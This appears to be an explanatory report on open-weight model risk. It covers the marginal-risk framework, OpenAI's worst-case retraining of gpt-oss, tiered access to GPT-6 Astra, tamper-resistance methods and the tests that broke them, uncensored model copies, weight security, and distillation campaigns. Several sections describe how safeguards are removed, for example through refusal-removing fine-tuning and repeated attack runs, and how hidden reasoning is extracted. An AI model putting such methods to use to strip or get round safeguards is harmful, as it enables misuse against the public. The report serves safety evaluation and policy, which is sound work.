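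On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a US Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). The accompanying press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal. The senators objected to how Meta had chosen to release the model as well as to the leak, calling the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their central worry, that open models "once released to the public, will always be available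 to bad actors". They found it easy to imagine spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA, but this was a prediction, not a report of actual misuse.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but Meta restated its commitment to open science. VentureBeat quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and within weeks it reported that Meta planned to allow commercial use of its models. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone who accepted the licence, and it did the same with Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025. Meta apparently decided that wide use of its models mattered more than an approval process that did not keep them private.

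### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools, such as web search or proprietary models. They think this is more useful than asking what harm a model could do, as the senators did about LLaMA. Their assessment has six steps. To show how the steps work, suppose that a developer has a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write programs to exploit them. The developer is considering publishing the weights, and expects another company to publish an equivalent model in six months.

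1. **Identify the threat.** The developer names one kind of misuse and the people who might attempt it. Here, a criminal gang with moderate skills wants to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate assessment, because it has other ways to find flaws, and so would a different misuse such as writing phishing emails.

2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have programs called fuzzers, which feed a piece of software with unusual input until it crashes, and free toolkits such as Metasploit for exploiting known flaws. They also have an advantage that has nothing to do with AI, since they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with them all. The developer should test what the gang could do with these tools and with the open-weight models of the day.

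3. **Describe the existing defences.** Well-run organisations protect their systems in several layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. Software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and publish corrections. Hospitals often install these late, so the developer should look at what hospitals really do and not at what they ought to do.

4. **Estimate the marginal risk.** This depends on the alternative. If the developer would otherwise offer the model through an API, a rough estimate is

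 added harm = months until an equivalent is public × (monthly harm with open weights − monthly harm with an API)

If the gang and others like it would carry out ten more attacks a month with the weights and four more with the API, releasing the weights six months early adds 6 × (10 − 4) = 36 attacks. The API still enables some attacks because a provider cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.

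5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the model too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Google has used language models to extend the automatic testing of open-source software, for example. An open release would reach small software projects that could not get through a vetting process. A period of access for defenders alone would let them correct some flaws before attackers could look for them.

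6. **State the uncertainties.** The six months is a forecast, and the added harm doubles if it turns out to be twelve. The formula also assumes that the developer's own release would not help others to catch up or to go further, and that attackers gain nothing from an early start once the equivalent appears.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws in early 2024 and found a low marginal risk. They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded at this with an open-weight model, and the older tools were good. That conclusion doesn't apply to the model in the example, which does things the older tools cannot. For that model, the framework suggests that the risk is real but temporary, and that the developer should keep the weights private for at least a few months while defenders use the model. The conclusion would be different if an equivalent model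 were due next week.

The estimate also depends on what other developers do. If the company expected to publish the equivalent model applies the same test, it may wait too, which would make the delay much longer than six months.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered at least one step. This explains some of the disagreement about open models, because the studies were answering different questions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only risks that someone has already thought of and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing ones. Even a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm may follow, because users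 can fine-tune the model later, and a model that reasons better is more useful to anyone who gets around its safeguards. The 2026 framework proposes deciding in advance which events should prompt a new comparison.

### The arguments over open weights

Kapoor and colleagues also make a case for open weights. Their team included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which had published models. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside. They also need a fixed copy to repeat an experiment, and companies regularly retire proprietary models. Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate research, such as simulating online behavior, including abuse.

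Publishing the weights also saves other companies money. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A company that builds on the published weights doesn't have to spend that, so more firms can compete. Hospitals and banks can run the model on their own machines without sending anyone confidential data. A single developer no longer decides for everyone what a model may say. Kapoor and colleagues compare reliance on a few models with the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws, which affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same processor designs.

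They qualify several of these claims themselves. Finding out where a model's biases came from requires the training data as well as the weights. Developers of open models usually can't see how people use them, which may make the models harder to improve. Open weights do little to reduce the market power of chipmakers.

Advocates of restraint accept many of these benefits but think some models are too dangerous to publish. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers should not release some future models openly, at least at first, and should look for other ways to provide the same benefits. A company could, for instance, give researchers deeper access to a model on its own servers. Supporters of open release reply that such research would depend on the company's permission. OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 had to let it see their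 papers before publication, and a less scrupulous company could use such a rule to suppress criticism.

The other main argument for restraint is that nobody can recall published weights or monitor all their use. The clearest evidence comes from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues find that open models created a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. Once someone has fine-tuned a model on pictures of a person, people with no expertise can use it to make such images, and many of these models run on a phone. Later models with better safeguards do not help, because the old ones are still available.

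Supporters of open weights point out that hosted models aren't safe either, since users have bypassed their safeguards, sometimes through the provider's own fine-tuning service. But a provider that discovers such a weakness can correct it for everyone, which the developer of an open model cannot do. The objection is stronger where monitoring wouldn't work anyway, as when requests from attackers and defenders look the same. On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found no significant advantage for people with a language model over people with only the internet. Those studies tested the models of that time, so they provide little evidence about stronger ones.

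Many of the benefits of publishing a model do not require the newest one. A historian of AI, a hospital with confidential records or a student who wants to study a network's internals can do a lot with a model that is a year old. The fact that publication cannot be undone matters most when a model has a dangerous capability that no public model has yet. Delaying publication therefore removes much of the marginal risk and only some of the benefit. Of the benefits, competition suffers most from a delay, because a company that builds on last year's model may not be able to win customers from the developer of this year's.

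### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore acted as the attacker. They assumed a skilled team with good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

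First, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used specialist questions and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They did not release these versions.

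OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety rules, sets two danger levels: High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The team compared its versions with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was below High in both fields, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. In cyber skills, the extra training made almost no difference, and every version scored below o3. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures were general, such as wasting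 time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The model card also found that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI then published the weights.

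The second finding needs careful reading because it compares the other models with gpt-oss as released, not with the version trained to be dangerous. The other models do worse than that version, but Wallace and colleagues had not retrained them in the same way, so this comparison underestimates them. The marginal risk lies somewhere between the two results. To measure it properly, the team would have had to do the same training on every rival model, which it lacked the capacity to do.

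Wallace and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their training sets were small, their software for running the model as an agent was basic, and they did not try further pretraining, which might have restored dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. A determined attacker might therefore get further than they did. Most of their tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, not attacks themselves. Although SecureBio ran its own tests, OpenAI designed the study, set the thresholds and made the decision.

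The team also warned against looking only at marginal risk. If every developer publishes a model slightly stronger than the last, open-weight models can reach High or Critical without any single release appearing to matter. GPT-2's credibility scores illustrate the same problem on a small scale. Less than a year after the team's August 2025 assessment, Kimi K3 carried out a complete attack on a simulated network. That was a different test, but the assessment is clearly a poor guide to what developers can safely publish now.

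Even so, the method is much better than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it. However, it is expensive and most useful to a developer willing to withhold the weights if the result is bad.

### Restricted cyber access to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cyber skills. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it found two unknown flaws in a browser's code and used them together.

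OpenAI did not choose a single form of release. It divided access by what people wanted to do:

| Users | Access |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Advanced cyber work, from the start |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work | Advanced cyber work, after the testers |
| Everyone else | Astra with its usual safeguards, which block advanced cyber requests |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | Astra with stricter limits on cyber requests |

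This arrangement is possible only because OpenAI runs the model. If it published the weights, every recipient would get all of Astra's abilities. OpenAI can also move people between groups and correct the safeguards when they fail. The safeguards do sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, and other filters have to catch the rest.

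The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expects them to interrupt some harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that the same abilities would make attackers more effective without proper safeguards.

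If open-weight models catch up within months, the restrictions cannot keep these abilities from attackers for good. They can give defenders time. Suppose that Astra could find a certain set of flaws, and that defenders who have access correct a fixed share r of the remaining ones each month. When attackers get an equivalent model after t months, the share still open to them is

(1 − r)ᵗ

Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models four to eight months behind. The table shows the result for both ends of that range and how it changes if most defenders have to wait two months for access.

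| Corrected each month | 4 months | 4 months, with 2 lost | 8 months | 8 months, with 2 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 66% remain | 81% | 43% | 53% |
| 30 per cent | 24% | 49% | 6% | 12% |

The monthly rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A four-month lead can help defenders a lot, but it helps very little if they work slowly, and a slow start can waste much of it. OpenAI can therefore safely restrict access to a handful of testers only briefly. It then has to admit defenders quickly enough to use the lead, even though each new member raises the chance of letting in an attacker. But OpenAI can revoke a member's access the same day it discovers they are an attacker, which isn't possible with someone who has LLaMA's weights.

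The calculation may underestimate the lead, since open-weight models could take longer to match Astra than they took to match weaker models. It may also overestimate how much the repairs help, because a hospital that never installs the corrected version of a program remains vulnerable, and some old medical and industrial equipment cannot be updated at all. The lead helps protect that equipment only if its owners use the time to disconnect or replace it.

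## Making safeguards last in released weights

Filters, monitoring and account bans can protect a hosted model like Astra, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that they can't protect published weights. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but users can switch it off. The only safeguards in the weights themselves come from training, which can teach the model to refuse harmful requests or leave it without knowledge of a dangerous subject.

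Further training can remove a model's refusals at low cost, and it can also weaken them by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmless data became more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a model only to teach it about the company's products may therefore weaken the safeguards without noticing. A student model distilled from a safe teacher can lose them too. To make safeguards last, researchers have mainly tried training models to resist later modification and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

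### Training a model to resist modification

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard that scrambles its internal response to text on a dangerous subject. They then repeated three steps 750 times:

1. They simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps to recover the blocked knowledge.
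2. They measured how much of the knowledge the attacked version had recovered.
3. They adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it had been.

The training therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = λ × (average recovery after simulated attacks) + (damage on harmless text)

The team set λ to 3 or 4. A higher value puts more weight on resistance and less on general ability. How the team measured recovery also mattered. When they trained the model to make the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training it so that the attacked version spread its probability over many possible next tokens worked for the whole simulated attack.

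The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways. It measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but leave out the dangerous details. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The rival is the best of the four other methods compared.

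| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| With TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| With TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Best rival, average after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, with TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR was far more durable than earlier safeguards, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the TAR model gave harmful answers in 63.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the protection was weaker against some kinds of training they had not simulated.

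### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, using the weights that the methods' developers had published. They broke both, mostly with the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed each method could withstand.

The random order of the training examples greatly affected how well attacks on TAR worked. The original test code always used the same order, so an attack that failed once would fail every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran three of TAR's original attacks five times each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought biology accuracy back to about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 per cent, not far below the original model's accuracy. An attacker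 can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The results also depended on the attack software, small changes to its settings, and how the testers asked the questions. The first published TAR model seemed to do no better than chance on biology questions. When the team put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its written answers, it scored over 45 per cent without any attack. A second version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. It also did worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than the developers had used, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

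In perhaps the most telling experiment, Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on harmless text that it was never meant to forget, and much of the blocked knowledge came back. That text could not have taught the model about weapons, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RepNoise failed a similar test, so both methods had apparently hidden the information instead of removing it.

The original averages hid some of this. Of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset. A good average over these attacks is weak evidence about the worst case, which is what matters if one successful attack releases the knowledge.

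Hossain and colleagues later ran a much broader test, putting 21 models, five with extra protection, through nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination of model and method. Another program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly they complied. Every model's highest score was above 0.74. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the protected model got 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected one. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

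The team also ran its own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data. After careful tuning, one defence cut the harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Methods that cannot stop a determined attacker may therefore still reduce accidental damage, although the benefit varied greatly between models. Preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that larger models are about as easy to tamper with as small ones.

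Most of this research assumes that an attacker will retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, the success rate against protected models rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also criticises earlier tests for this assumption, arguing that people who run a model themselves may never need to change its weights. Developers of defences keep trying new ideas. *Fool's Gold* (2026), for example, proposes deceiving the attacker.

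### What a sound test includes

A claim that a safeguard lasts is only as good as the attacks behind it. The retests suggest that testers should:

- State what tools, data and budget the attacker has. Qi and colleagues compare this with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.
- Repeat each attack with different random choices, search over its settings using standard software, and report the worst result as well as the average.
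- Ask questions in several formats and read the written answers, instead of checking only which multiple-choice letter the model prefers.
- Train the model on harmless, unrelated data and see whether the blocked knowledge returns.
- Include attacks that involve no training.
- Measure general ability before the attack, in case the safeguard has damaged the model, and include harmless questions close to the blocked subject.
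- Measure general ability again after the attack. In one of Hossain and colleagues' unrestricted runs, a model became very willing to answer harmful requests, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent, so its answers may have been of little use to anyone. They therefore counted only attacks that cost a model no more than a tenth of its score.

Measuring safety throughout the attack, as *TamperTest* does, also helps. A safeguard that fails after 50 steps can look the same at the end as one that fails after 5,000, although the second takes an attacker more compute to break.

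*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering tests in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, though OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss was an exception. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether developers can make models resistant enough to tampering to meaningfully hinder misuse.

### Filtering the pretraining data

If fine-tuning cannot reliably remove knowledge, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained several models that differed mainly in whether their training data had been filtered. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

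The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. A single term, such as "pathogen", isn't enough to flag a document. About 92 per cent of documents pass at this stage, which needs only a cheap text search.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. It tries to distinguish text on the dangerous subjects from ordinary biology, and the program discards any document that it scores above a set threshold.

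The second stage took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation used to train the model, so filtering adds little to the total. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main pretraining phase and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The less strict version filtered the main phase in the same way and used both stages only in the final phase, where it removed 5 per cent of documents, so it also lost a lot of harmless biology text.

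The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on the team's tests of other abilities, which covered common sense, reading and 53 non-biology subjects from MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

To test durability, the team fine-tuned the models on the kind of text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. They also passed the test TAR had failed. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the blocked subjects. This is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked that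 knowledge.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original biology part of WMDP, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the team showed the models the questions without the choices.

It also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even inaccurate biology made them better at guessing.

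Resistance to 10,000 steps is less than it sounds. One attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at roughly $200, or 2 cents a step. More generally,

cost of an attack = steps × cost per step + cost of the data

On a model 100 times larger, the same number of steps would cost about $20,000, which a well-funded group could still afford. But the number of steps needed may change with model size, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered models, so filtering has not yet been through the kind of broad comparison that revealed weaknesses in other methods.

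O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the larger obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they cover fairly harmless material. Collecting accurate text on dangerous subjects would require experts and might cost tens of thousands of dollars. But once someone has published such a collection, later attackers can use it for free.

### Where filtering does not help

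A model can use information it never learned if someone includes that information in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. A user could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine. The team notes that a person could also read the search results without a model, so the added danger may be small when the information is easy to find and understand. It may be greater when the user needs help interpreting or combining several documents.

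Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the supplied text, but no defense the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is still useful against less persistent users, and it resisted some other attacks better than filtering alone.

Filtering works less well on behaviour than on facts. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that helping with a weapon requires precise facts, which appear in few documents, whereas being abusive or complying with a harmful request requires no special knowledge. A model may even have to recognise abuse to avoid it.

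Cybersecurity is likely to be harder than biology for a related reason. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand code, notice where it goes wrong and test its guesses, all of which ordinary programming also requires. A developer could filter out instructions for particular attacks, but removing everything that teaches the underlying skills would also make the model a poor programmer. TAR's result in the table above does not settle this, because it is based on questions about cybersecurity and not on attempts to break into systems. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, and they acknowledge that in real use, developers would have to decide what to filter out across many subjects with both good and bad uses.

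Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

### Modified models in circulation

Many people remove safeguards from released models and share the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had compressed and repackaged them into 8,164 more versions, most of them suited to ordinary computers. About 89 new models appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that, as the work became easier to automate. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough for many laptops, made up 41 per cent of the total.

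Removing modified models is difficult because other people repackage them. They made about 1,800 repackaged versions of one account's 192 modified models, so deleting the originals would have left those versions online. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of all the repackaged versions, so Hugging Face could slow the supply by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 versions, disappeared from the site after the count, but 10a Labs says other copies of those models are still in circulation.

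These counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a single AI model to classify the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. It also counted pages on the site, several of which may contain the same weights. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition that included models that never had safeguards, and found 11,598 models. All 84 models in a random sample they checked lacked safeguards. 10a Labs also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so removing safeguards does not always work completely.

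Lin and colleagues report that 25 of their models had been downloaded over a million times each. The most popular was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. Developers use this general-purpose base model for all kinds of work, so its total is almost useless for measuring misuse. Even for a model that someone has deliberately modified, a download count does not show who downloaded it, whether they ever ran it or what they asked. Automated systems may download the same file many times, and one person can pass a single download to thousands of others. Totals for the original also miss people who get a repackaged version. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads went to models at least two modifications away from their starting point. People also have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, such as security testing or writing fiction.

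Applications built on the models are better evidence of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 411 (25 per cent) as openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It considered the rest ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots, at 37 per cent, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16 per cent each. A published program shows what its author intended, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm.

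There is less evidence of actual use. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services and 229 GitHub applications that ran on models without safeguards, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. The services offered erotic role-play, in some cases involving children, malicious code, and help with hacking. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced users taught newcomers to build their own versions of criminal chatbots that others were selling. Researchers could find these cases because people had publicly advertised a service or asked for help. Someone who downloads a model and uses it alone leaves no such trace, so the documented cases cannot be used to estimate how common private misuse is.

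## Protecting a model that is offered only as a service

A company that sells access to a model through an API has to protect both the weights and the information in the model's answers. It can restrict the weights to a few employees and the machines that run them, but it has to give the answers to paying customers.

Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat distillation as a contest between a teacher model that has to stay useful and a student model that adapts to whatever outputs it gets. A worked solution to a programming problem is valuable both to a customer and as training data because it shows how to solve the problem. A provider can hold back material that most customers can do without and turn away customers it distrusts, but every good answer still passes on some of the model's abilities.

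### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on protecting weights. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company that one of the co-authors runs, the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

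| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking units on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
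| SL5 | The most capable states, with this theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developers rarely claim one of these levels in public and instead describe their measures or the attackers they have in mind. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could give only a personal estimate of the levels developers have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new protections were aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers outside governments, and did not cover the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3, but without protection against some insiders. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists encrypted copies of the weights and tighter access controls, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. An outsider can't tell from such a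 list how long the protection would hold against a skilled team. The first version of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them gives security staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic's measures in 2025 included such limits. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, for example, takes up about 610 gigabytes, so a thief would need 17 hours to copy it at 10 megabytes a second, or a week at 1 megabyte a second. The limit need not inconvenience customers, since a thousand-word answer takes up only about 6 kilobytes.

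Keeping a model's weights private does not protect the developer's methods. Someone can pass on a training technique in a short conversation or pick it up from a colleague's screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The report lists 44 ways of obtaining such know-how and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting it.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

A model can be distilled without stealing anything from a data centre. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised if it happens inside one company or under a licence that permits it. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically using one model's outputs or reasoning, without permission, to train or improve another. In 2026 American developers described distillation on a far larger scale than Alpaca's, carried out through false accounts.

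The first detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of other answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers |
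| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, programming, data analysis, computer vision | The same kind of data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing that fitted MiniMax's public plans |

MiniMax thus accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

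Anthropic made further accusations in a September report, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 customer requests to it through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, and of getting Claude to reproduce reasoning that the service had hidden.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a suspicious pattern from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity across more than 15,000 users. It says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The operators had manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption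 or getting into a database. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* notes that the company could not say whether a single actor was behind all of it.

The requests were spread thinly across accounts. Accounts averaged about 700 exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, 56 over ten days in September, and four over two days in OpenAI's case. The periods differ, so these averages don't show a trend. Many ordinary programmers send more requests than this, so a cap on each account's use would have caught few of these accounts unless it was low enough to make the service useless.

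### Detection, identity checks and shared warnings

Providers look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says the suspicious requests stood out for their volume, repetitive structure and concentration on a few skills valuable for training. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic has built classifiers that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, and other tools that link accounts acting together.

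Distillers are hard to detect without also flagging innocent customers, because nearly all customers are innocent. In an invented example, a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so 91 per cent of the flagged accounts are innocent. If linking accounts cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, the detector flags only about 100 ordinary customers, and about a tenth of the flagged accounts are innocent. This is why a provider would rather act against a whole network than against one odd account. OpenAI says it takes action against between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, but it has not said how many it later restores.

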